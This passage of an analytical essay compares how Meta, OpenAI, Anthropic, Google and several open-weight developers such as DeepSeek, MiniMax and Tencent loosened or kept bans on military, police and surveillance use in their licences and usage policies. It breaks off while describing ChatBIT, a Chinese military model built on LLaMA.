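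Meyer did connect the policy change with the political reaction to the Reuters story. The House of Representatives' committee on the Chinese Communist Party publicly noted the story, and Michael McCaul, who chaired the House foreign affairs committee, said it showed the need for export controls on American AI. Such controls could have stopped Meta from publishing its weights at all. Meta told Reuters, in a reply Meyer quoted, that one old version of Llama made no difference when China was investing so heavily in its own AI. In his post, Clegg answers the same critics by presenting open models as an American strategic asset.

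Meta has not publicly said when it decided to make the exception, who asked for it, or whether the Reuters report changed the date or the text of the post. Most likely, the partnerships came first and the report made it more urgent for Meta to present them as a service to national security.

### Meta's case for military use

The simplest of Clegg's three connected arguments is that Llama can help protect the United States and its allies. Armed forces have to process large amounts of text. Clegg pointed out that open-source software had for decades supported American defence research and helped people find security vulnerabilities. An open-weight model also suits secret work, because an agency can run it on its own machines without sending anything to Meta.

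Clegg's second argument was that the world's open standard for AI should be American. He expected one such standard to spread around the world, as Linux did for servers and Android for phones, and to become embedded in finance, manufacturing and infrastructure "whether the United States engages or not". His third argument was about competition with China, which was investing heavily in its own open models. If American models were widely used, developers around the world would improve them, which would help the United States keep its lead.

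The argument from allied security supports an exception fairly directly, if one accepts that allied armed forces will use the model well. The argument about standards supports it much less. A model becomes a world standard because millions of programmers build on it, and they could have done so without Scale AI using it to plan operations. Clegg asserted that the military uses would help establish American open-source standards but did not explain how.

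Meyer's explanation was that Meta had a reputation to defend. Clegg used the term "open source" thirteen times in the body of the post, although Llama did not meet the Open Source Initiative's newly issued definition of open source AI. Meta did not disclose its training data, and it restricted how people could use the model. Those restrictions included the military ban, so Clegg was promoting Llama as the open standard while announcing uses that its terms forbade.

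Meyer also suggested a possible legal reason for Meta's concern about the label. The Linux Foundation explained in 2021 that open-source encryption software can be subject to US export restrictions unless it is publicly available with no limits on passing it on. If the government treated AI the same way, a model with Llama's terms might not qualify as open. Meta therefore had good reason to persuade the government that its version of openness served the national interest.

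Competition with China also makes the case harder to defend. Publishing the weights gives them to American contractors and Chinese laboratories at the same time, and the military ban did not physically prevent either from using them. Clegg would presumably reply that the United States gains more than China if the world builds on American models. That may be right, but it is a prediction about markets, and it does not justify keeping the ban for a friendly country that Meta has not yet named.

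### The objections

Zena Assaad, an engineer at the Australian National University, wrote that Meta's decision "appears to contravene" its own policy. Meta cannot break this policy by granting permission, because the policy binds users, and an owner can usually allow one user more than the general terms do. But a company that publishes a ban and announces uses that contradict it gives the public a false idea of what it allows. Meta could easily have met that part of the objection by adding one sentence to the Llama 4 policy.

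Llama powered AI features in Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, and Assaad also warned that users of these services "may inadvertently be contributing to military programs". She argued that developers often train models on what users type, that Meta had not been open about Llama's training data, and that it was unclear whether people could opt out.

Conversations with the AI assistant in WhatsApp do not change a copy of Llama that a contractor has already downloaded. They could affect military use only if Meta trained a later version on them and a contractor then adopted that version. Any one person's contribution would be tiny, though this may not reassure someone who objects to war on principle.

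Developers who worked on Llama have a more specific complaint, which is that they never agreed to help plan military operations and Meta did not ask them before it made the exception. Clegg credited the success of open source partly to "the contributions of thousands of developers around the world". Many of them had accepted terms that forbade military use, and some had published their own improved versions of Llama under those terms.

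However, Meta never promised that the ban would last. The policy gives the location of its "most recent copy", which suggests that it might change. The OPT and first LLaMA licences also expressly gave no rights to third parties, so an outside developer could not have used those licences to hold Meta to the ban.

The Llama 2 licence gives developers a better argument because, as between themselves and Meta, they own the modifications they make. Meta can lift its own restriction for a contractor, but it is not clear that it can license another developer's modifications for military work. Suppose a university in Brazil improved Llama 2's ability to read maps and published the modified model under Meta's terms. An American contractor that wanted to use it for military planning would have Meta's permission to use the original model, but might still need the university's permission to use the improvements.

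Assaad also warned that if anyone can inspect a model, an adversary can look for weaknesses in military tools that depend on it. She recalled that in 2022 some contributors to open-source projects added anti-war messages and, in some cases, code that deleted files on Russian and Belarusian computers. A military user can reduce the danger by checking and freezing its own copy of the weights, and the further training that produced Defense Llama was not public. But an adversary could still practise attacks on the ordinary Llama 3 model and then try the successful ones on Defense Llama.

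### Muse Glimmer and the end of the written ban

Meta stepped back from open-weight releases after Llama 4. According to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*, the company reorganised its AI work under Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI, and at first appeared to be withholding the weights of its new Muse models. On 10 August 2026 it released the open-weight Muse Glimmer, which has about 30 billion parameters. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) recommended it for local use, where data stays private. The model fits on a single consumer graphics card and needs no network connection, which would also suit a military unit in the field.

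Meta released Muse Glimmer under Apache 2.0, which has no list of forbidden uses. Meta's *Muse Glimmer 30B GGUF*, the model card for a compressed version, lists as out of scope only uses that break the law, including trade law, and uses that the Apache licence prohibits. The card does not mention armies, weapons or surveillance. Meta's risk assessment in the same document covers chemical and biological threats, cyberattacks and loss of control.

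In a paragraph of advice to developers, the card refers to "Our Usage Policy", followed by the word "link" in brackets where Meta apparently forgot to insert an address. Such a policy would probably not bind people who download the weights. The Llama licences explicitly make their policy binding, and Apache 2.0 has no equivalent clause. Meta could have added conditions to Apache 2.0, but the card states that all the released files come under that licence and lists no extra conditions. Because the card mentions the policy among recommendations, it is most naturally read as advice too.

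Developers welcomed the licence because it was simpler. *Introducing Muse Glimmer* (Willison, 2026) called it "a step up from the janky Llama licenses of old". *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (Saini, 2026) quoted Amanda Brock, head of the open-technology group OpenUK, praising a true open-source licence "without any commercial restrictions". She added that the model was not fully open source, because Meta had released the weights without the training data and code. Neither comment was about the loss of the military ban.

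Meta also seems to have been thinking about developers. Saini described the release as an attempt to win them back from Chinese models such as Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2. In an essay quoted by Constellation Research, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, repeated Clegg's view that the United States and its allies should lead in open-source AI. He opposed restricting access to foreign open models and asked for looser American rules on training data. Meta may have dropped the military ban mostly because it wanted a licence that programmers already knew and trusted.

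Muse Glimmer's Apache 2.0 licence permits military use more widely than the 2024 announcement did. Clegg's exception applied to the United States, and Meta later extended it to chosen allies. Apache 2.0 gives the Chinese army the same permission as the American one, though export controls and sanctions may still restrict particular users. Governments do not need to ask Meta to use the model, and Meta can no longer complain that an unfriendly army has broken its terms by doing so.

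Muse Glimmer also strengthens Assaad's concern about people who contribute without knowing it. Meta lists "information from Meta's products and services" among the model's training data, alongside public data and data from third parties. Meta does not specify which products or what kind of information, but it has used some material from its services to train a model that any armed force may use.

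Meta did not extend the same terms to its larger model. On 15 October 2026 it published the weights of the 816-billion-parameter Muse Spark Open. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as the Muse Spark 1.2 model that Meta had promised to open in August. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) states that the weights come under a new Muse Model License, which has some commercial terms but is free for many developers. The announcement does not mention military use. A defence contractor can adopt Muse Glimmer under a licence its lawyers have known for years, but for Muse Spark Open they would have to check the new licence and any policy it incorporates.

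## How did OpenAI, Anthropic and Google loosen their terms?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google mostly host their models, so they have more control over users than Meta has with Llama. But all three also relaxed their positions on military or intelligence work between January 2024 and February 2025. OpenAI deleted a ban from its usage policies. Anthropic kept its rules and made exceptions for selected government agencies. Google withdrew a public pledge about its own conduct, which had never been part of its customers' terms.

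### OpenAI deletes the words "military and warfare"

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies banned activity with a high risk of physical harm and named "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. The version OpenAI published that day still banned users from harming themselves or others, and gave developing or using weapons as an example, but omitted the words "military and warfare".

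OpenAI did not announce the deletion. Its changelog entry for that day mentions only clearer policies and more guidance for particular services. According to Palazzolo's *ChatGPT Coming To an Army Near You*, the change went mostly unnoticed until The Intercept reported it two days later in *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024).

Niko Felix, an OpenAI spokesperson, first told The Intercept that the company wanted universal principles that were easy to remember, because ordinary users could now build their own chatbots with its tools. In a later email he said that it wanted to pursue some national security work, and mentioned a plan to create cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. A spokesperson told Army Technology that these tools would help secure open-source software used in critical infrastructure, and that it had been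 unclear whether the old policy's ban on "military" uses covered such work.

The second explanation accounts for the deletion better, since the three deleted words were already easy to understand and simplifying the rules was a poor reason to drop them. The uncertainty about DARPA was probably real. Like Meta's policy, the old text listed military use under a heading about physical harm, so lawyers could disagree about whether it covered harmless military work. But OpenAI could have resolved that uncertainty by exempting defensive cybersecurity. Deleting the words also opened the way to military work unrelated to DARPA.

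Felix would not tell The Intercept whether the remaining ban on harm covered all military use. Heidy Khlaaf, then an engineering director at the security firm Trail of Bits, thought the emphasis had shifted from safety to legality. Warfare and weapons development are often lawful, so a policy that stresses compliance with the law allows much that the old one banned. She also considered language models too biased and inaccurate for use in war.

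Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, suggested that OpenAI could now support military operations as long as its models did not directly help to develop weapons. She thought it would be disingenuous to claim that such work was unrelated to weapons, which depend on the command systems around them. For example, the old wording plainly banned using the models to assign crews and fuel to a bombing raid, but the new wording bans this only if planning a raid counts as using weapons.

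It is unclear how much the deletion changed in practice. In 2023 OpenAI had declined to tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the old ban as the Pentagon's interest grew. Custom chatbots on its platform suggested that US military personnel were already using ChatGPT for paperwork. Sarah Myers West, managing director of the AI Now Institute, a research group, thought the new language was still vague about enforcement. She also criticised the timing, given the use of AI to target civilians in Gaza.

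### OpenAI's policy today

OpenAI has since required military customers to get permission. By October 2025, its terms prohibited use for "national security or intelligence purposes without our review and approval", and the current version adds law enforcement. On paper, this is stricter than the January 2024 text, which apparently let an army use ChatGPT to plan supply deliveries without approval. The weapons ban now also covers procurement, so a defence ministry may not use the service to buy missiles unless OpenAI makes an exception.

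OpenAI may exempt a partner from "certain restrictions", but the policy does not specify which ones. The conditions that OpenAI sets for every national security customer do not include the weapons ban. OpenAI could therefore waive the ban for a particular customer, and outsiders might never learn of it.

### Anthropic makes exceptions for selected agencies

Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), which took effect that September, had no general ban on military use, but it forbade designing, marketing, distributing or using weapons. It also banned "battlefield management applications", which it grouped with facial recognition and predictive policing as ways of tracking people. It had no provision for offering governments different terms.

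The version that took effect on 6 June 2024 introduced the clause that lets Anthropic tailor its restrictions to a government customer by contract if it judges the safeguards adequate. Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government* explained the first use of this clause. Selected agencies could use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence where the law allowed it, for example to combat human trafficking, detect covert influence or sabotage campaigns, or provide early warning of military activities. Anthropic still banned disinformation campaigns, censorship, malicious cyber operations and the design or use of weapons. The exceptions applied only to models at level 2 on Anthropic's scale of how dangerous a model could be, so a more dangerous model would need a new decision.

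Anthropic argued that early warning of an attack would open "a window for diplomacy" to prevent it. That is true, but an analyst who finds where an army is massing also learns where to strike it. The weapons ban would stop the agency from using Claude to guide a missile, but it is less clear whether the ban would stop a commander from acting on a report that Claude had helped to write.

Anthropic had also changed the public text of its weapons ban. The 2023 policy forbade people to "utilize" weapons. The June 2024 policy left out that word, though Anthropic's post still described the ban as covering use. A separate rule against facilitating violence probably covered most uses of weapons. The current policy is much more explicit. It forbids developing or operating software for "targeting, fire control, or engagement", and fitting weapons to drones or other unmanned vehicles.

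On 7 November 2024, three days after Meta announced its exception for Llama, Anthropic, Palantir and Amazon Web Services said that US intelligence and defence agencies could use Claude within Palantir's platform. Axios' *Anthropic, Palantir, Amazon team up on defense AI* (2024) listed expected tasks, including finding patterns in large amounts of data, reviewing documents, and helping officials make urgent decisions while leaving the final say to them. Amazon hosted the system, which could handle information classified up to "secret", one level below top secret. Palantir's platform already met the government's accreditation rules, so the partnership gave Anthropic a way to meet them.

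The news report *Anthropic teams up with Palantir and AWS to sell AI* said that Anthropic would consider factors including an agency's "willingness to engage in ongoing dialogue" when tailoring its terms. A critic who reposted the report on the Effective Altruism Forum said this was lip service unless Anthropic had a proven way to assess that willingness. The critic also argued that Anthropic's policies could not guarantee harmless use, especially on Amazon hardware that the company could not control or inspect.

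The argument that hosted models are easier to police is weaker when the model runs on another company's hardware. If an agency uses Claude through Palantir's software on another company's secure cloud, Anthropic would probably depend more on its partners and the agency itself to report a breach of its terms. However, its partners still need its agreement to keep offering Claude.

By 2025 the defence work had expanded. In a post about its agreement with the Department of Defense, Anthropic said it had built Claude Gov models specifically for national security customers and that Palantir had integrated Claude into work on classified networks. It also said that Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory would offer Claude to more than 10,000 staff, partly for research on nuclear deterrence. This research may be compatible with the weapons ban because it need not involve designing warheads, but the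 public cannot tell how the laboratory separates permitted research from weapons design.

### Police use and surveillance

Anthropic has always had stricter rules for police than for many other users, but it has changed how it writes them. *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page from ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to such documents, dates the latest version to 12 November 2026.

| Subject | September 2023 | June 2024 | November 2026 |
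|---|---|---|---|
| Police work in general | Forbidden, with listed exceptions for US agencies | Forbidden, with listed exceptions for agencies in any country | Forbidden if it impairs liberty or human rights, or falls under a specific ban |
| Back-office work | Allowed, including document summaries and accounting | Also includes internal training | No separate exception |
| Decisions about suspects and offenders | Parole and sentencing decisions forbidden | Criminal justice determinations forbidden, including parole and sentencing | Also forbids suggesting whether to investigate, charge or arrest someone |
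| Tracking people without consent | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden, including by analysing data already collected |

The June 2024 policy allowed only the police uses on a short list, but the present policy allows any police use it does not ban. A detective who wanted to translate a witness's letter once had to argue that this was back-office work, but now only has to avoid the bans on monitoring people and suggesting decisions.

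Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) announced new wording for its rules on police use, effective September 2025. Anthropic said the old exceptions had made it hard to tell which uses it permitted, and that the update did not change what was allowed or prohibited. The claim that nothing changed is plausible for the main uses, but harder to verify for police work that the old exceptions did not mention.

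The wording on surveillance has become stricter. Anthropic's current policy covers data that someone has already collected, which AI2's "real time" clause does not.

Two days after the reworded policy took effect, *Anthropic irks White House with limits on models' use* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that Anthropic had refused to let contractors working with federal law enforcement agencies use Claude for tasks that included surveillance of US citizens. Its limits also affected the FBI, the Secret Service and Immigration and Customs Enforcement.

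Albergotti's sources were two anonymous senior Trump administration officials. They were hostile to Anthropic and suspected it of enforcing its rules selectively for political reasons. Anthropic declined to comment. The refusal the officials described is believable because it follows from the published policy, and one of them acknowledged that the policy had long been in effect. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Wants to Be the One Good AI Company in Trump’s America* cites a separate source, who said that agencies were using Claude for national security work, including cybersecurity, while the policy restricted domestic surveillance. The charge of political bias has much less support, since the officials gave no example of Anthropic allowing the same use for a customer it preferred.

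The officials also complained that Anthropic had not defined "domestic surveillance" in a police context and could therefore interpret it broadly. This is a fair criticism of the drafting, because a contractor building a tool for searching case files needs to know in advance whether the tool counts as surveillance.

Albergotti argued that traditional software does not work this way, because a government agency with Microsoft Office can use Excel to count weapons or pencils. An agency might also pay for an AI service and then discover that it can't use the service for part of its work. The comparison with Excel is weakest for surveillance. A spreadsheet stores what officers have already found, but a language model can read thousands of people's messages and pick out the ones worth following up, which would otherwise take a large staff.

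OpenAI's wording at the time was easier for police to comply with. It prohibited "unauthorized monitoring of individuals", which Albergotti took to allow legal monitoring by police. As with a general ban on unlawful use, the state itself decides what is authorised.

OpenAI has since made its surveillance rules more specific. Users may not monitor or profile people's private information without their authorisation, build facial recognition databases without consent, or use biometric data to identify people in public spaces in real time. They also may not predict that someone will commit a crime "based solely on their personal traits or on profiling". This rule closely resembles a ban in the European Union's AI Act, and because of the word "solely", it may not cover a system that also considers evidence of what the person has done. A police agency now also needs OpenAI's approval, which may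 include an exception to some of these rules.

Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models through Azure, restricted police use of facial recognition over the same period. In 2020 it said it would not sell the technology to US police departments until a national law governed it. In May 2024 it changed the terms of its Azure OpenAI Service to bar facial recognition by or for US police departments. It also barred police anywhere in the world from using real-time facial recognition on mobile cameras, such as body cameras, to identify people in uncontrolled settings. These terms cover only facial recognition and do not stop US police departments from using the service to summarise reports or search text messages.

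### Google withdraws its pledges

Google made its pledges in 2018 after an outcry over Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. EPIC, a US privacy group, says in its statement *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025) that the company did not renew the contract and committed not to develop weapons or certain surveillance systems. Google's 2018 principles listed four kinds of AI application that it would not design or deploy, but the company removed the list on 4 February 2025.

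| What Google ruled out in 2018 | Position from February 2025 |
|---|---|
| Technologies likely to cause overall harm, unless the benefits substantially outweigh the risks | Google assesses whether the benefits substantially outweigh the risks |
| Weapons, and other technologies that mainly serve to injure people | No equivalent |
| Surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms" | No equivalent |
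| Technologies whose purpose contravenes international law and human rights | Google says its work will stay consistent with widely accepted principles of both |

Google's 2018 pledges had not excluded the armed forces as customers. The company said at the time that it would continue to work with them on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. The surveillance pledge ruled out only surveillance that violated international norms, and a government could argue that its wiretapping laws met those norms.

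Google's post *Responsible AI*, published on the day of the change, said the company was updating its principles around innovation, responsible development and collaboration, but did not mention that its list of prohibited uses had been removed. Love, Solon and Alba (2025) reported the removal for Bloomberg in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*, after viewing screenshots of the earlier page. A TechCrunch report quoted in *Google removes pledge to not use AI for weapons from website* (Werdmuller, 2025) credited Bloomberg with spotting the change first. The list was still online on 30 January, according to *Google drops pledge not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (Tiku and De Vynck, 2025).

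James Manyika, a senior vice president, and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, wrote the post, which appeared shortly before the company's annual results (SiliconANGLE, 2025). They argued that AI had grown from a niche research topic into a general-purpose technology, and that governments and international bodies had since published common standards. They also pointed to global competition for AI leadership. They wrote that democracies should lead, and that companies that share democratic values should work with governments to build AI that "supports national security".

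These arguments explain why Google might want more defence work. But a belief that democracies need strong armed forces is a much more direct reason to drop a ban on weapons than to drop one on surveillance that breaks international norms, which is hardly necessary for a democracy to defend itself. Google did not separately explain why it deleted the surveillance ban.

Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that the change came a few weeks after Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, attended Donald Trump's inauguration. The timing is equally consistent with a wish to please the new administration and with Google's stated reasons, because Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had all moved towards defence work in the previous year and Google's pledges made it harder to compete with them.

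In Amnesty International's *Google's Shameful Decision to Reverse its Ban on AI for Weapons* (2025), Matt Mahmoudi, a researcher at the organisation, said that Google had set a "dangerous precedent". Google's new wording promised human oversight and due diligence to align its work with what users want, with social responsibility and with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights called this reference to human rights almost meaningless in *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025).

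Google's post promised to stay consistent with international law and human rights, but it no longer excludes any named product. International law permits most weapons, so a company that refuses only unlawful ones can still build a missile guidance system.

The principles were never a licence, so the binding rules for customers are in other documents, such as Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy*. This policy forbids generating or distributing content that "tracks or monitors people without their consent", and using biometrics without "legally-required consent". None of the eight items in the list containing these bans mentions weapons or armed forces.

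Google's customer terms are therefore stricter on surveillance than the pledge it withdrew. The pledge allowed surveillance that met international norms, but the ban on tracking has no stated exemption for police with a warrant. The biometrics rule is looser, because it requires consent only where the law does. Google has also simplified this policy. Google's *We’re updating our Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* announced exceptions for some educational, artistic, journalistic and academic uses, but none for governments. Cloud customers must also obey Google Cloud's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026).

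### Comparing the three methods

When a company deletes a ban or a pledge, anyone with an old copy can find the change by comparing the texts, though this is a weak safeguard unless someone is checking. Journalists were watching both OpenAI and Google and reported the deletions within days. Google also left its 2018 post online, with a line at the top directing readers to the new principles.

Anthropic was more open about the change itself. It announced its exceptions and keeps superseded policies on its website. However, the details of what an agency may do are in a contract, so Anthropic could agree to a broader exception without changing its public policy, and journalists would have no old and new text to compare.

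The methods also differ in who benefits. OpenAI's deletion applied immediately to every armed force that could use its service, whether or not the company wanted it as a customer. Anthropic could choose which agencies and uses to allow, so it could approve foreign intelligence analysis while still refusing domestic surveillance. Google's withdrawal allowed the company to pursue weapons and surveillance contracts without breaking a public promise, but gave customers no new permission.

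## Why do newer open-weight models often carry no military clause?

A developer can drop a military ban without editing its old policy. It releases its next model under a permissive licence and leaves the older model under the restricted one. Meta did this with Muse Glimmer in August 2026, and AI2 and DeepSeek had done it earlier. Journalists caught the deletions at OpenAI and Google because a page had changed, but when a developer changes licences between models, it doesn't delete any text that they could notice.

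### Bans that disappeared between releases

In August 2023 AI2 published Dolma, a large text dataset, under one of its ImpACT licences, which forbid military weapons work and military surveillance. In February 2024 it released OLMo, a language model trained on Dolma, under Apache 2.0, which has no military ban. Dolma kept its ban until April, when AI2 moved it to an open data licence.

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 under the company's 2023 licence, which rules out all military use. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, under the MIT licence, and in March it released an updated V3 under the same licence. DeepSeek advertised the new licence but did not mention that it dropped the military ban.

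Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* quotes DeepSeek's statement that it trained R1 on top of V3's base model. DeepSeek's 2023 licence required every derivative of V3 to keep at least the same restrictions, including the ban on military use. Any other company that built R1 from V3 would have had to keep that ban, but DeepSeek could drop it because it owned V3.

Even lawyers could miss the change. Three months after R1 came out, *Open Source Licensing Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Application* (Teplitskiy, Howard and Kouadio, 2025) stated that only R1's code was under MIT and that a custom licence still barred military use of the trained model. Those were the terms for the original V3, not R1.

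Google's Gemma models never had a military clause, but the *Gemma Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) forbade tracking or monitoring people without their consent and generating content that facilitates violence. On 2 April 2026 Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0, the first Gemma with a standard open-source licence. In *Gemma 4* (2026), Google promised that developers could build "without the need to navigate prescriptive terms of service", but did not mention the rule on tracking. A police force that used Gemma 3 to follow people through camera footage without their consent would have broken its terms, but Gemma 4's licence allows this use. Google also gave up the right, reserved in the older terms, to restrict a user's access remotely if it suspected a breach.

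The Chinese company Tencent published *Hy3 preview* under its own community licence on 23 April 2026, then released the finished model, *Hy3*, under Apache 2.0. The preview's licence probably banned military use, because Tencent's standard acceptable use policy bans it for both language models and image generators. On Tencent's Hugging Face page, users thanked the company for removing a clause that had excluded the European Union, but nobody in that discussion mentioned military use.

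### Current licences that keep the ban

Tencent still applies the older terms to some models. Its licence for the Hunyuan Image 3.0 generator forbids use "For military purposes" (Tencent, 2025). It also forbids high-stakes automated decisions in law enforcement, though a police force could argue that its decisions are not automated because an officer makes the final one.

In January 2025 MiniMax, another Chinese developer, told users not to "in any way associate with any military purpose". It then released its M1 model under a standard permissive licence, according to a survey by the consultancy IntuitionLabs. In February 2026 it restored the ban in slightly narrower words (MiniMax, 2026) and has kept it since.

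| Release | Commercial use | Military use |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-01, January 2025 | Free for companies with up to 100 million monthly users | Forbidden, including any association with it |
| M1, June 2025 | Free | No clause |
| M2.5, February 2026 | Free | Forbidden to "support any military purpose" |
| M2.7, 2026 | Only with written permission | Same as M2.5 |
| M3, 2026 | Free up to $20 million in yearly revenue, with notice to MiniMax | Same as M2.5 |

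MiniMax also cut its list of prohibited uses from nine items to five between M2.5 and M2.7. It dropped the clause on personal information, which could have limited some surveillance. It kept the military ban, evidently by choice, since it was rewriting the list.

In August 2024, Black Forest Labs released FLUX.1 [dev] under a licence that bans military use, and a faster version, FLUX.1 [schnell], under Apache 2.0, which has no such ban. The company sells commercial licences for FLUX.1 [dev], the model with the ban.

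Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, has tightened its terms without any apparent concern for military use. Its *Modified MIT License* (2025), written for Kimi K2, adds only one condition to the MIT licence, which is that very large businesses must display the model's name. For Kimi K3, released in July 2026, Moonshot began asking American companies that host the model to sign commercial agreements. Companies that write their own licences in 2026 often do so to protect revenue, and a military ban does little to protect it.

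### The open-source objection

Neither the Open Source Definition nor the Free Software Foundation's definition of free software makes an exception for military use. The Open Source Definition bars licences from excluding any field of endeavour, and gives business and genetic research as examples. The Free Software Foundation, which publishes the GPL, a widely used copyleft licence, begins its definition with the freedom to run a program for any purpose.

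The rule has a practical purpose. Programmers routinely build software from hundreds of components written by strangers. If each author could exclude uses they disapproved of, one might ban work for armies and another work for oil companies, and nobody could use a program containing both components to serve either group. Companies would need to check every component's licence against every customer.

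The GPL also stops distributors from adding restrictions. On the Hugging Face page for M2.7, a commenter told MiniMax that the military ban conflicted with the GPL and made the model useless for contributing to most free software. That objection depends on whether the ban covers code the model writes. MiniMax's licence restricts use of the model and its derivatives but does not mention output. A volunteer who uses M2.7 to fix a Linux graphics driver is probably not supporting a military purpose just because some navies run Linux.

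The objection is stronger against DeepSeek's 2023 licence. DeepSeek claimed no rights in what users generate, but added that "No use of the output can contravene any provision" of the licence. A programmer who used the original V3 to write part of a GPL program could not safely offer that part for every use, because DeepSeek's terms would forbid the military use that the GPL allows.

### Legal review and competition for users

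A company's lawyers need to study Apache 2.0 only once, but they must read each custom licence separately, and MiniMax has written four in under two years. Teplitskiy and colleagues told companies that permissively licensed code carries the least risk, and advised them to have a qualified lawyer check the terms of any free model early in a project.

The military clause may account for little of this disadvantage. Teplitskiy and colleagues listed the military ban among DeepSeek's restrictions but still described its licensing as permissive and meant to encourage adoption. Programmers also dislike custom licences that prohibit no uses. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, called Kimi K2's licence "janky", the same word he had used for Llama's, although Kimi K2's adds only the display requirement to the MIT licence.

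Most of the anger over MiniMax's M2.7 licence concerned its ban on commercial use. When M3's licence relaxed that ban but kept the one on military use, users thanked MiniMax for a "community-friendly license" and did not comment on the military ban. A developer can apparently keep a military ban and still please most of its users. Developers more often drop the ban because they want a standard licence, and standard licences don't list forbidden uses.

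Competition makes a standard licence attractive. *Consider making Minimax Text free software, as license is proprietary*, a request on MiniMax's Hugging Face page, named DeepSeek, Microsoft, IBM, Alibaba and AI2 as already having released free models. IntuitionLabs lists Mistral 3, the largest of Alibaba's Qwen3 models, and GLM-4.5 and 4.6 among the models released under plain MIT or Apache terms. A developer that attaches conditions has to offer something these models lack. Google also had a large following to keep, with over 400 million Gemma downloads by April 2026.

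Chinese developers have another reason to avoid custom terms. The newsletter Interconnected argued that the US government could block Moonshot's agreements with American hosts, because the Commerce Department can prohibit certain transactions with companies from countries it considers adversaries. A user who downloads a model under Apache 2.0 signs nothing and pays nobody, so a transaction is harder to identify.

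McDuff and colleagues' counts of Hugging Face models fit this account. The share of licensed models with use restrictions fell from about a quarter in January 2024 to about an eighth in 2025, although the two counts may not have included exactly the same licences. The number of models with restrictions still rose, but the number without them rose much faster.

Pressure for openness can also lead a company to withhold its weights. A MiniMax employee told critics of M2.7 that some colleagues had opposed releasing the weights at all, and that a mass backlash would help those colleagues block the next release. If they had succeeded with M2.7, the model would have stayed on MiniMax's servers, where the company could have enforced its military ban by cutting off access.

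### Do the restrictions add burden without protection?

Critics of use restrictions say they burden careful users without stopping anyone else. An army can download a model and ignore its terms without the developer finding out, while a bank that manages a navy's pension fund has to pay a lawyer to decide whether it may use MiniMax M3 for that work.

DeepSeek made a common defence of use restrictions in its 2023 licence, before it dropped the ban on military use. It said the restrictions covered only very specific situations and gave the company grounds to act if someone misused the model. Under the MIT licence, a developer that found its model in a missile would have no licence term to invoke, even if the army responsible admitted using it.

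If Contractor and colleagues are right that cautious corporate lawyers make some restrictions work without enforcement, the same caution produces both the burden and the protection. A clause that makes a bank hesitate should also make a weapons manufacturer hesitate, since both have legal departments and reputations to protect. The critics' argument is therefore weaker for large companies than for armed forces that keep their software secret and small contractors that nobody is watching.

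Standard clauses, like those in McDuff and colleagues' licence generator, could reduce legal costs, because lawyers could learn them once, as they have learned Apache 2.0. But a licence with a standard military ban would still fail to meet the Open Source Definition.

### Do the old terms matter once newer models are free of them?

A new licence usually leaves older models under their old terms. Google updated its *Gemma Terms of Use* the day before it released Gemma 4, and kept them in force for the earlier models. By then developers had made more than 100,000 variants of Gemma, and anyone who distributes one built on an earlier version must still pass on the ban on tracking people without consent. The original DeepSeek V3 also remains under the company's 2023 licence, which is irrevocable. This protects users from losing the model but does not release them from the military ban. AI2 was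 unusual in relicensing Dolma, which it had already released.

It is also hard to escape the old terms by training a new model. Google and DeepSeek, like BigScience, count distilled models as derivatives, so a contractor that used Gemma 3 to train a smaller model would have to follow Gemma 3's restrictions.

But most users can switch to a newer model. A police supplier that Gemma 3's terms rule out can adopt Gemma 4, which Google describes as its most capable open model family. An army barred from the original V3 can use R1, which DeepSeek built from the same base. The old terms matter most to users who have already adapted the older model. A supplier that had trained Gemma 3 on thousands of police reports would have to repeat the training and testing on Gemma 4. That could delay a small firm but would be a minor expense for a defence ministry.

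Unrestricted alternatives weaken the bans on current models too. MiniMax forbids all military use of M3, but an army can download Hy3 instead. Armed forces that distrust Chinese models can choose Gemma 4 or Muse Glimmer. MiniMax's ban would disadvantage an army only if M3 were clearly better at a task the army cared about, and only until another developer released a comparable model under a permissive licence.

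## Have the clauses kept armed forces and police from using the models?

Meta's ban on military use did not stop Chinese military researchers from building on Llama, and they described the work in academic journals. It is much harder to tell how many organisations obeyed such clauses, because obedience leaves little evidence. A company that hosts its service has more power over users. Microsoft used that power against an Israeli military unit in 2025, but only after journalists had reported what the unit was doing.

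### ChatBIT

The best-documented breach involves ChatBIT, a model that answers questions on military subjects. *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, June 2024) presented the model in a Chinese defence journal. Three of the six authors worked at the Beijing Institute of Technology and one at Minzu University of China. The other two, Geng Guotong and Li Weiwei, worked at separate institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the leading research body of China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA).

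The team wanted a model for open-source intelligence, which analysts draw from publicly available material, but existing language models invented too many facts for this work. They collected about 100,000 military dialogue records online and used them to further train Meta's LLaMA-13B, a model with 13 billion parameters.

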